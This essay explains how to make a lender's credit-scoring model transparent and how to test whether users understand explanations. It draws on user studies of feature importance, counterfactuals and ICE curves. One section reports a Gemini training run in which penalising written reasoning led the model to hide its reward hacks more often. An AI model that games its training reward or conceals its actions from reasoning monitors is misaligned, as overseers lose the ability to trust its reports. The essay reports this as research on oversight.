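Bao and Zeng describe a range that runs from minimal transparency, where users see only the output, to complete transparency, where they can also see the code and the input data. Minimal transparency makes it easy for a maker to deceive users about a result. Complete transparency can expose private data and overwhelm people with technical detail. The lender has several options in between:

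| What the lender discloses | What the refused applicant can do with it |
|---|---|
| The result | Learn that the answer is no |
| The names of the three features | Check that the lender didn't use something it shouldn't, such as nationality |
| How much each feature raised or lowered the score | See what counted against them |
| The formula and the bar of 50 | Check the arithmetic and work out what any change would do |
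| The code, the method of choosing the weights and the records of past borrowers | Find out, with expert help, whether the evidence supports taking off 6 points per loan |

A lender can disclose how its model works without people being able to follow it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (not Peter Lipton, the philosopher who wrote about contrast) distinguishes three meanings of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in the whole of it and work out its output. It is *decomposable* if a person can understand each part separately, such as a single weight. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure used to train the model.

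The lender's formula is simulatable, since applicants can work out their own scores on paper. If the lender added 200 more features, each weight would still make sense by itself, but few people would finish the sum. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, adds that a decomposable model needs inputs that people can readily interpret. An applicant could not interpret "customer segment 7: −6 points", for example. A deep neural network is usually neither simulatable nor decomposable. Its maker can describe every step of the training, but nobody could predict from that description whether the network will approve a particular applicant.

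According to the survey, any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That is true if algorithmic transparency means that people can follow the calculation from input to output, which is how *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines it. But people can follow a model's calculation without knowing how it was trained. The lender could publish its formula without revealing whether the 6 points per loan came from repayment records or from a manager's guess. An auditor or an applicant who disputes the rule would want to know.

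### Working out feature importance

A maker that won't publish its model, or whose model is too complicated to read, can give users feature importance scores instead. The refused applicant's scores against the lender's average applicant come from multiplying each difference by its weight:

| Feature | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
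| Open loans | 4 | 2 | +2 | −6 | −12 |
| Years of history | 5 | 10 | −5 | 2 | −10 |
| Payments on time (%) | 80 | 90 | −10 | 0.8 | −8 |

The contributions add up to the whole 30-point gap between the two, because the 20 points that the formula subtracts from everyone's score cancel out.

The 24 points for open loans in the lender's refusal letter come from comparing the applicant with someone who has no loans, while the 12 in the table come from comparing the applicant with someone who has two. If the lender gave both figures without their baselines, the applicant would reasonably think one was a mistake.

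Loans rank first in the table, yet the nearest counterfactual for this applicant changes only credit history. The contribution of history reflects how far the applicant falls short of the average, which is five years. A counterfactual search can go past the average, and this one changes history because a typical spread of history is worth 8 points and a typical spread of loans only 6. Bringing only loans to the average would leave the applicant with 42 points, below the pass mark of 50. The applicant would pass with 52 if loans and history were average, just pass with 50 if loans and payments were, and fail with 48 if history and payments were.

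If the lender also discloses the average applicant's values and score, the applicant can divide −12 by the two extra loans, recover the weight of −6 and eventually reconstruct the whole formula. For other models, the scores reveal much less. In a generalised additive model, each feature has its own curve instead of a single weight:

prediction = starting value + f₁(first feature) + f₂(second feature) + …

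A user can read this kind of model one curve at a time. The curve for open loans, for example, might be flat up to two loans and then fall steeply, a shape that a single contribution wouldn't show.

Many models aren't sums, so the effect of one feature depends on the others. Shapley values account for this by averaging each feature's effect over every possible order of switching the features, one at a time, from the baseline to the applicant's values. Suppose the lender took another 6 points off anyone with more than three loans and less than six years of history. The refused applicant would then score 24, which is 36 below the average applicant. If loans switch before history, loans lower the score by 12 points and history lowers it by 16, because the switch in history triggers the penalty. If history switches first, it lowers the score by 10 points and loans lower it by 18. The average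 contributions are −15 for loans and −13 for history, while payments stay at −8.

These numbers add up correctly to −36, but the applicant can't tell from them that the lender has a combined penalty, or that closing one loan would remove it. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Three features have six possible orders, but ten have more than three million, so software usually estimates Shapley values instead of computing them exactly.

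### Experiments with visible and hidden models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose flats for which both versions nearly always gave the same prediction. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

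In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 flats and then judged 12 more. Those who had a model first guessed what it would predict for each of these 12 flats, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting the model's output. People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were worst, and were less accurate on average than even those who saw no weights.

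Participants estimated the prices of ordinary flats less accurately than the model did, so they would have gained by following it more closely. But people who saw the simple model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. Those who saw the weights did report more confidence in their model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment, which had 750 participants and prices at a tenth of the New York level.

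**Noticing mistakes.** One flat had three bathrooms but only one bedroom. The model didn't account for this and priced the flat far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't, so their own estimates were worse. The second experiment gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought that the weights might distract people from the flat itself. They also considered that people who had correctly guessed the model's high price might be reluctant to move away from that number. The last two experiments help to separate these explanations. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the flats before hearing about a model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people did not guess the model's prediction, so they had no earlier number to stick to. Visible weights again made people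 worse at correcting mistakes, but the difference between visible and hidden models was no longer significant when they saw a red notice saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Distraction fits these results best, although the researchers didn't measure what people looked at. A clerk who has the lender's formula on screen might similarly overlook an application that lists 15 years of credit history for a 20-year-old. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own judgement first, and hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them. Their experiments gave some support to the first two ideas but didn't test the third.

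Later studies have also found modest benefits at most. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals and showed about half of them the curves of a generalised additive model. Among participants who had to decide in advance whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who saw the curves chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. Across all participants, the average error was 108.8 bikes with the curves and 115.9 without. Neither difference was significant, and the researchers calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to reliably detect so small an effect on accuracy. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes mattered more, with 73.9% choosing to use the model when they could do this and 51.1% when they couldn't.

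In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) used the same task with a model they had deliberately made flawed by training it on too little data. It predicted, for example, that more people would rent bikes in strong winds. The 42 participants knew the model was imperfect. They practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the right answer each time. On new cases their average error was 99 bikes, compared with 121 for the model. They also correctly answered 33% of the questions about where the model went wrong, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

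All of these participants saw the model's curves and could also consult a chatbot or written guidance, so the pilot can't show how much the curves helped. They also expected mistakes and received feedback, unlike most people who use a system at work. A lender could give its clerks similar practice with past applications that the formula got wrong.

A maker also has to choose what form an explanation of a model should take. For *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms, and explained each network with a simpler model that approximated it. The 340 participants saw a list of weights, a decision tree or both. Weights helped most for wine, where the features had fairly regular effects, and trees helped most for mushrooms, where the effects were less regular. Participants found trees harder to use from memory than with the tree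 in front of them, so they predicted the output less accurately. The choice should therefore depend on the model and on whether users will be able to see the explanation when they need it.

People also did worse at changing a feature to reverse the output than at predicting the output. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think this is because reversing it requires reasoning backwards. An applicant could have the same trouble with the lender's formula, so a maker that publishes a formula should still offer counterfactuals.

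### What language models write about their reasoning

Nobody can read a large language model's weights and learn how it reaches an answer. However, many of these models write out steps before answering, and some products show users the steps or a summary. This text resembles a transparent explanation, but it may omit what led to the answer. Even if it is complete, readers may misjudge which parts mattered.

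Google has published an example of such an omission. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts were reward hacks, which earn a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

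In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google has released. The result still gives makers a reason not to train a model to write reasoning that users find reassuring, because this could have a similar effect. Even before the change, about one hack in nine went unmentioned.

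Readers can also misjudge reasoning that is in front of them. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed one sentence at a time from reasoning that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple maths problems, then had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions, in each of which they had to identify which of four sentences had influenced a later one.

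Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised accuracy only to about 40%. Participants were more accurate with DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than with Qwen-3 (20.9%), so some models' reasoning may be easier to interpret than others'.

In one problem, a man runs several 60-metre sprints, and the model wrote at one point that each sprint is 60 metres. Removing an earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the length of the sprints, made no difference to this step, although most readers would probably say the step depended on it. But removing a remark about breaking the problem down step by step led the model to begin planning what to find first instead.

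This example also shows a weakness of the test. The length of the sprints was in the original problem, so the model could still use it after the researchers removed the restatement. And a change in the next sentence doesn't necessarily change the final answer. Levy and colleagues have therefore shown that readers can't assume the text influenced the model in the way an argument would influence a person, but not that readers would be equally bad at identifying why a model reached its conclusion. Their finding fits the earlier experiment with GPT-4, whose explanations made people much more confident about predicting the model but hardly more accurate.

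Some models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so users wouldn't find those steps in the written reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of steps.

Other researchers directly study what happens inside the network. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the output changes. This helps developers and auditors, who can compare the findings with the written reasoning. It offers lay users little so far, because the findings concern thousands of patterns and connections, and someone has to turn them into a short account that may itself mislead.

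A user without access to the network can still change the input and see whether the output changes. For example, a lender might use a language model to assess applications, and a clerk might suspect that an applicant's postcode affected the result. The clerk could submit the same application with a different postcode. If the recommendation changed every time the clerk tried this, the postcode mattered, even if the model's written reasoning didn't mention it.

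### Objections to transparency

The pricing experiments bear out Bao and Zeng's worry about overload. Eight weights were enough to make people worse at predicting a model, and most models in use have far more. The lender can reduce the problem by putting the main points first and leaving the rest for anyone who wants it:

"Your score was 30, and we approve at 50. Our average applicant scores 60. Compared with that applicant, you lost 12 points for having more open loans, 10 for a shorter credit history and 8 for more late payments. The full formula is on the next page if you want to check our arithmetic."

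Bao and Zeng's concern about privacy mainly applies to the most complete disclosure, which includes the records of past borrowers. The lender can publish its formula and its averages without identifying anyone, but applicants would need those records to judge whether the weights are justified. An independent auditor could examine the records in confidence, much as the Court of Justice lets a court or authority examine trade secrets, though applicants would then have to trust the auditor.

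Bao and Zeng also think that people's needs are too varied for them to agree on how transparent a system should be. The lender can vary the level of detail by giving applicants the short version, clerks the formula and auditors the records. But the lender then decides who sees what, and could use "differing needs" as an excuse to withhold the formula from applicants. It could avoid this by letting anyone ask for the next level of detail and giving a reason if it refuses. It should also date the formula, since Bao and Zeng warn against treating a system as fixed and the lender may change the weights later.

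Another objection is that users may treat a model as objective and disinterested. Bao and Zeng fear that responsibility for decisions then passes to the model, which becomes a "fictitious duty bearer". The experiments give this only limited support. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that visible weights didn't make people follow the model more closely on ordinary flats. People also followed predictions about as closely when they were labelled as a model's as when they were labelled as a human expert's. But nobody in these experiments had to answer to the person affected. A clerk who has to defend a refusal has more reason to say that the formula decided, and a column of exact numbers makes that claim more convincing. The explanation should therefore state who chose the features and who set the bar at 50.

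Bao and Zeng cite a 2018 article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, *Seeing without Knowing*, for the idea that transparency lets people hold those responsible to account. The article is mainly a critique of that idea. Ananny and Crawford argue that people who can see inside a system don't necessarily understand it, and that even if they do, they may have no power to change it. The pricing experiments only partly support the first point. People who saw eight weights understood the model poorly, but people who saw two understood it better than anyone else, so disclosure can help people understand a model if it is simple enough.

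The second point holds even for a model as simple as the lender's. An applicant may understand that each loan lowers their score by 6 points and still have no way to challenge the rule. Ananny and Crawford therefore want to examine the people and institutions around a model as well as the model. For the lender, these include the managers who set the score needed for approval, the clerks who handle complaints, and the staff who record payments, whose mistakes no formula would reveal.

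## How to test whether users have understood

If the lender asks recipients whether they understand their refusal letters, most will probably say yes. The lender will learn little from this, because people often can't tell how much they have missed until they have to use what they know.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) called this problem the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they tested it. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of these work, answered a question about the mechanism of each, such as how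 to pick a cylinder lock, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to write the accounts, and lower still after the questions.

The illusion was weaker for facts such as capital cities, for film plots and for procedures such as cooking pasta. People know whether they can name a capital, but find it much harder to tell whether their explanation of how a zip works is complete. They may also confuse knowing the parts' names with knowing how the parts work together. An applicant who can name the three features in the lender's score could easily feel they know how the lender combines them.

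Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, concludes that most people overestimate their understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could make this worse, because people may feel they know whatever they can easily look up.

### The same illusion with AI explanations

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether feature importance scores produce the illusion. Participants played private lenders on a fictional loan platform and saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Red and blue shading showed how much each feature raised or lowered the estimate from a baseline of 32%, the default rate in the data. The model used seven features and combined the votes of 100 decision trees, which made it too complex for anyone to read directly.

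Forty people took part in video calls with a moderator, and 107 took part online by themselves. After exploring the spreadsheet, they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked and answered eight questions. Six questions asked for the model's estimate in a new case, to within a range of 20 percentage points. The other two asked which of three requests the model considered most or least risky. Finally, participants saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage:

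| Stage | With a moderator | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group answered an average of 2.85 out of eight questions correctly, and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have averaged 1.86, so both groups had learned something, but only enough to answer about one more question correctly.

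Writing an account of the model significantly lowered the ratings only when a moderator was present. The online participants spent less time on it, an average of 6.7 minutes compared with 10.9 for the moderated group, and probably thought less about the gaps in their understanding. Answering the questions didn't significantly lower the ratings in either group. People could get five of the eight questions wrong and still feel as confident as before, but their confidence fell when they saw the right answers.

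Some of the final drop is unsurprising, since anyone told they got three of eight questions right will rate their understanding lower. Everyone also saw the explanations before the questions, so the experiment can't show how much people learned from the shading and how much from the predictions. But in both groups the rating was highest just after people explored the explanations, which is when a maker would normally ask for it.

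In the moderated group, 85% of participants agreed that the procedure helped them judge their own understanding, as did 69% of the online group. A lender could therefore use a short quiz with answers to train its clerks as well as to test its explanations.

### Five kinds of question

Suppose the lender shows its clerks this explanation of a refusal:

"We refused this applicant, who has made 80% of payments on time, because the score was 30 and we approve at 50. More payments on time, fewer open loans and a longer credit history all raise the score. With one open loan instead of four and six years of history instead of five, the score would have been 50."

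The lender can then ask five kinds of question, which run roughly from the least demanding to the most:

| What the clerk has to do | Sample question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read back what the letter contains | What score does an applicant need? | 50 |
| Predict a new case | Another applicant has also made 80% of payments on time, but has no open loans and eight years of history. Will we approve? | Yes. One loan and six years would be just enough, and this applicant is better on both. |
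| Name a change that would reverse the output | We refused someone with 80% of payments on time, one open loan and five years of history. What would have led to approval? | One more year of history, for example. |
| Spot a wrong output | An applicant aged 19 has made 90% of payments on time, with one open loan and twelve years of history. The system gives a score of 70 and approves. Should you accept this? | No. A 19-year-old can't have twelve years of credit history, so someone should check the record. |
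| Recognise what the explanation can't tell them | By how many points would closing one loan raise the score? | Cannot tell |

A clerk who correctly gives the pass mark as 50 has found the right sentence, but may only have copied the number. Failing this question is more informative than passing it, because someone who can't find the pass mark won't be able to answer the harder questions. Even specialists can fail at this level. MIT Technology Review describes a study in which some users of tools for visualising models couldn't say what the visualisations showed.

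The most common test in experiments on contrastive explanations is to predict the model's decisions in new cases. A clerk who does this well understands roughly how the model behaves, at least for cases like those in the test. But that understanding may come from prior knowledge rather than from the explanation, as it partly did in Celar and Byrne's alcohol experiment. The choice of cases can also inflate the score, since a clerk who always answers "approve" will do well if most cases are approvals. The lender should use equal numbers of approvals and refusals, and include some cases where the model's decision goes against common sense, as long as the explanation gives clerks enough information to work out the answer.

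Naming a change that would reverse the output is the task closest to what a refused applicant needs to do. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people were worse at this than at predicting outputs, so users who predict well may still be unable to do it. The question has several right answers. In the sample case, closing the last loan would also have led to approval, with a score of 54, so the lender has to run each suggestion through the model before marking it. Someone who has never read the letter will often be right by giving sensible general advice such as "pay off your debts". A right answer is also only about what changes the score, not what makes people repay.

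To spot a wrong output, the clerk has to compare it with the facts of the case. In the sample question, the system has applied the formula correctly to a record that can't be true. A clerk could notice this without any explanation, so passing may just reflect alertness. A clerk who rejects everything would also pass, so the test should include sound outputs too, and the lender should count how many of those the clerk wrongly rejects. Explanations don't reliably help with this task. Visible weights made people worse at correcting a model's price for an unusual flat, and in the study that MIT Technology Review describes, people stayed confident even when the researchers had altered the visualisations to make no sense. Whether clerks follow and overrule the system at the right times is a matter of reliance, which needs its own tests.

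The question about closing one loan is out of scope, which means the explanation can't answer it. Three fewer loans and one more year of history together add 20 points, but the clerk can't work out how much each contributes, so the right answer is "cannot tell". Some clerks will divide 20 by four and answer 5. The true figure is 6, and a clerk who had seen the formula would be right to give it. Because the right answer depends on the explanation as well as the model, a team that compares two explanations needs a separate answer key for each. Passing shows that the clerk knows what the explanation can't answer, unless the clerk chooses "cannot tell" whenever a question looks difficult. To detect that habit, the team can mix these questions with answerable ones and offer "cannot tell" for all of them.

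### When easy explanations mislead

Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people online on both answerable and out-of-scope statements. They compared four kinds of explanation, which would look like this for the lender:

- **Model architecture:** a description of the model's structure, such as "the score is a weighted sum of three features".
- **Decision surface:** a picture of which inputs lead to which output, such as a chart with open loans on one side and years of history on the other, coloured to show approvals and refusals.
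- **Counterfactual explanation:** "With no open loans, we would have approved you."
- **Feature importance:** "Compared with our average applicant, you lost 12 points for open loans."

Some statements were about information in the explanation. Others went beyond it, so the right response was that the explanation didn't settle the matter. Participants also reported how confident they were in their answers.

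Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are especially easy to misinterpret. People understood feature importance and decision surfaces well, but tended to draw conclusions that the explanations didn't support. They were overconfident in those conclusions, although their confidence was about right when the explanation contained the answer.

The lender's chart could mislead people in this way. A two-dimensional chart of loans and history has to hold the payment record fixed, say at 80% of payments made on time. A reader would see that someone with four open loans needs 15 years of history, and could easily conclude that everyone with four loans does, even though someone who has made every payment on time needs only seven.

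The evidence doesn't support a full ranking of the four explanations. On the out-of-scope statements, only counterfactuals differed significantly from the others, and people who saw them answered correctly just 39% of the time. People may also avoid "cannot tell" because they expect a test question to have a definite answer, which would make them look more careless than they are in ordinary life. Even so, the experiment shows a serious gap in most tests, which ask only about what the explanation contains. A team using such a test could choose the clearest format without noticing the false conclusions that people draw from it. Xuan and colleagues followed up in 2026 by studying how to repair such misreadings.

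### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most methods for explaining AI reach publication without any test on users. Estimates of how many vary widely because researchers have counted in different ways:

| Review | Papers covered | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|
| Keane and colleagues, 2021 | 117 on counterfactuals | 31% |
| Suh and colleagues, 2025 | 18,254 on explainable AI | 0.7% |
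| Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2026 | 617 from three machine learning conferences | 11% |

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) found in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* that researchers had tested only 21% of 100 methods of generating counterfactual explanations on users, and had compared only 7% with another method in a user study. Many studies compared counterfactuals in general with no explanation, which can't show whether a particular method is any good.

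The figure of 0.7% comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human experiment" and "user feedback", read the 253 papers they found, and counted 128 that had tested an explanation on people. This count is almost certainly too low, because a paper can report a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. The search terms also left out the word "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five had evaluated its method with users.

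In the most recent count, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer questions about papers from 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, as the researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Together, these counts suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of papers at machine learning conferences test explanations on people, and that the share has not clearly grown.

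Many existing tests are weak. Suh and colleagues found that researchers often just asked people whether something was explainable, or had them compare the new method with an obviously bad one. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. More recently, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* measured understanding by asking people "Is the provided explanation understandable?" One of the eleven surveys that *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) draws on found that researchers rarely measure whether users' idea of a model matches the model itself.

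People who use these methods at work have the same difficulty. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and only four had run a user study in the project they described. Fifteen said one challenge was not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation.

### A test plan for a small team

A team needs a comparison group that sees no explanation, because people can answer some questions from general knowledge and an explanation can make their answers worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) allowed for harmful explanations in their experiments with simple two-person games. All participants took a test, trained on examples and took another test, but only some received explanations during the training. The lender can run a simpler version with a single test.

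The number of people depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. A common rule of thumb is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual threshold for significance. For a difference of half a standard deviation, each group needs 64 people. In Chromik and colleagues' online group the standard deviation was 1.2 questions out of eight, so half of it is 0.6 of a question. Xuan and colleagues based their planning on 20 people per condition. By this rule, that is enough to detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, or roughly one question in eight.

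With those numbers, the lender could test its letter as follows.

1. **Write the questions before recruiting anyone.** Use two that ask people to read something back, four predictions, two changes that would reverse a decision, two outputs to check (one wrong and one sound) and two out-of-scope questions. Decide in advance what result would be good enough, for example that 80% of readers can name a change that works.

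2. **Try the letter on about 20 people and ask them to explain their answers.** This is too few to measure a modest improvement, but enough to find common misreadings. If one reader in five misreads a sentence, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. Rewrite the letter and any confusing questions.

3. **Recruit 128 new people who resemble the applicants.** Colleagues and students won't do if the letter is for people who have been refused loans. Chromik and colleagues paid their online participants £3.75 for about half an hour, which would come to £480 for 128 people, before the recruitment platform's fees.

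4. **Divide them at random into two groups of 64.** Both groups see the application and the refusal, but only one sees the letter. Let that group keep the letter in front of them during the test, as applicants would at home. Clerks who will have to work from memory should take the test from memory.

5. **Ask for ratings as well as answers.** Participants rate their understanding before the questions and again after seeing their results. A large drop means that the letter left people overconfident.

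6. **Compare the groups on the eight questions about predictions, changes and outputs.** Leave out the two reading questions, which the group without the letter can't answer. Score the out-of-scope questions separately. "Cannot tell" is the right answer to these for both groups, so if people with the letter choose it less often, they are reading something into the letter that isn't there.

7. **Read the wrong answers.** If many people think that closing one loan adds 5 points, the lender can either state the real figure or add that the letter doesn't give the effect of each loan. It should then test the new version on different people, because the first group has already seen the answers.

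## Correcting misreadings in conversation

By testing its letter, a lender can find and rewrite the sentences that many people misread, but it can't foresee every mistake a particular reader will make. A clerk or a chatbot can correct individual mistakes, because the reader's questions often reveal them. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi studied how to do this in *Explanation Navigator*, through interviews and then an online experiment.

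### How readers fill the gaps

The researchers interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Participants heard about a fictional applicant, Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network had given him a score of 31, and he needed 50. Participants then studied three explanations of the score, one at a time: feature importance scores, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves.

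An ICE curve shows how a model's output for one person would move if one feature varied and everything else about that person stayed the same. If f is the model and x₁, …, xₙ are the person's data, the curve for feature j plots

cⱼ(v) = f(x₁, …, v, …, xₙ)

where v takes the place of xⱼ. The refused applicant has made 80% of payments on time and has four open loans, so the lender's curve for credit history is 64 − 24 + 2v − 20, or 20 + 2v. This straight line gives the current score of 30 at five years and reaches 50 at fifteen. The curve for open loans is 54 − 6v, which falls from 54 with no loans to 30 with four. A neural network's curves can bend, so that more of something helps up to a point and then hurts.

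After each explanation, the interviewer asked the same four questions, and none of the explanations could answer them all:

| Question about Alex | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features affected his score most? | Yes | No | No |
| Did his current value of a feature raise or lower his score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher value raise or lower his score? | No | No | Yes |
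| What could he change to score 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

Participants usually answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they rarely noticed. Instead, they worked out an answer from their own assumptions about what the explanation meant.

Seven of the nine thought the features that changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones. The refused applicant could easily make this mistake, because the nearest counterfactual changes only credit history, while open loans account for more of the gap between them and the average applicant.

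Some participants used feature importance to work out what Alex should change. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values, so Alex should raise them. At the invented lender, this would be bad advice about open loans, because the refused applicant lost 12 points for having too many.

All nine judged importance from the shape of the ICE curves. One said of on-time payments that the feature "has the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". But the feature with the steepest curve may not have affected the result most. Suppose an applicant with 90% of payments on time, two open loans and five years of credit history scores 50, while the average applicant scores 60. Credit history explains the whole difference because the other two features are average, yet the curve for loans is steeper, at 6 points per loan against 2 per year of history. The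 slope also depends on the units, so the history curve would look much flatter if the lender counted months.

Participants also assumed that they could add up the effects shown by separate curves. The researchers classed what to change as a question users can answer from the curves, but adding effects is safe only when the features don't interact. The refused applicant scores 24 after a 6-point penalty for having both more than three loans and less than six years of history. One curve shows that closing a loan gains 12 points, and another shows that waiting a year gains 8. Each gain includes the 6 points from removing the penalty, so doing both gains 14 points, not 20.

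Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", after a programmers' term for a simplification that works until someone needs to know the details it hides. Whether an explanation leaks depends on the question. An ICE curve helps a reader who asks what another year of history would do, but it misleads one who asks which feature mattered most. The interviewer asked people all four questions after every explanation, which may have encouraged them to give an answer. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which assumptions people make than of how often they make them.

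### Why more explanations did not help

The researchers then put all three explanations on one screen. Participants could have answered every question by using them together, but they tended to pick the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One had ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the feature importance scores seemed to match that ranking, and took this as proof that the curves could rank features. Another couldn't make sense of the feature importance scores and relied on the curves alone.

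Participants then used a chatbot that matched each question to a suitable explanation. This made the right information easier to find, but many misreadings remained. One person read about feature importance and still thought the important features were the ones in the counterfactual. Another asked why the curves couldn't rank features, and preferred to keep using them because they also showed the effect of changes. The chatbot gave both people correct information but didn't tell them what was wrong with their earlier reasoning.

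A clerk could fail in the same way. Suppose the applicant reads the nearest counterfactual and says, "So my short credit history was the main problem." If the clerk just hands over the feature importance scores, the applicant has what look like two rankings and no reason to prefer the new one.

### Four steps to a correction

Research on learning suggests that people give up a misconception more readily when they read what it is, why it is wrong and what is correct instead. The researchers built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, on this principle. It keeps the original explanation on screen and handles each question in four steps. For example, the refused applicant might look at the lender's ICE curves and ask, "Which of these hurt me most?"

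1. **Detect what the person wants to know.** The applicant wants a ranking of the features behind their own score.

2. **Check whether the explanation on screen can answer.** The system compares the question with a stored description of the explanation, which covers its purpose, how the software produces it and what it can't show. The entry for ICE curves states that they can't rank features. If the curves could answer the question, the system would answer from them and stop here.

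3. **Say why not.** "These curves show where your score would go if one thing changed. They don't show how much each thing contributed to the score you have now." The system mentions only the limit that matters for this question, since a full list would leave the applicant to work out which ones apply.

4. **Supply an explanation that can answer.** "Compared with our average applicant, you lost 12 points for open loans, 10 for credit history and 8 for late payments."

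To test the method, the researchers recruited 320 people online and kept 316 who passed the attention checks. Each participant saw either feature importance scores or ICE curves. One group received only the explanation and a brief note on what it shows. Another used a version of the chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the last group used the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

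Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Six of the ten were out of scope, so the right answer was "cannot tell". The table shows how often people recognised these:

| Help before the test | Feature importance | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that only says what is missing | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

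Each step up in the table is statistically significant. The Navigator group also did better on the four questions that could be answered from the explanation, with 80.4% correct for feature importance against 67.6% for the group without a chatbot, and a gain of 13.4 percentage points for ICE curves. They would have done worse on these questions if they had simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, so they had become better at recognizing which questions could be answered. They still got more than a third of the out-of-scope questions wrong minutes after using the chatbot, and nobody has tested how much they would remember a week later.

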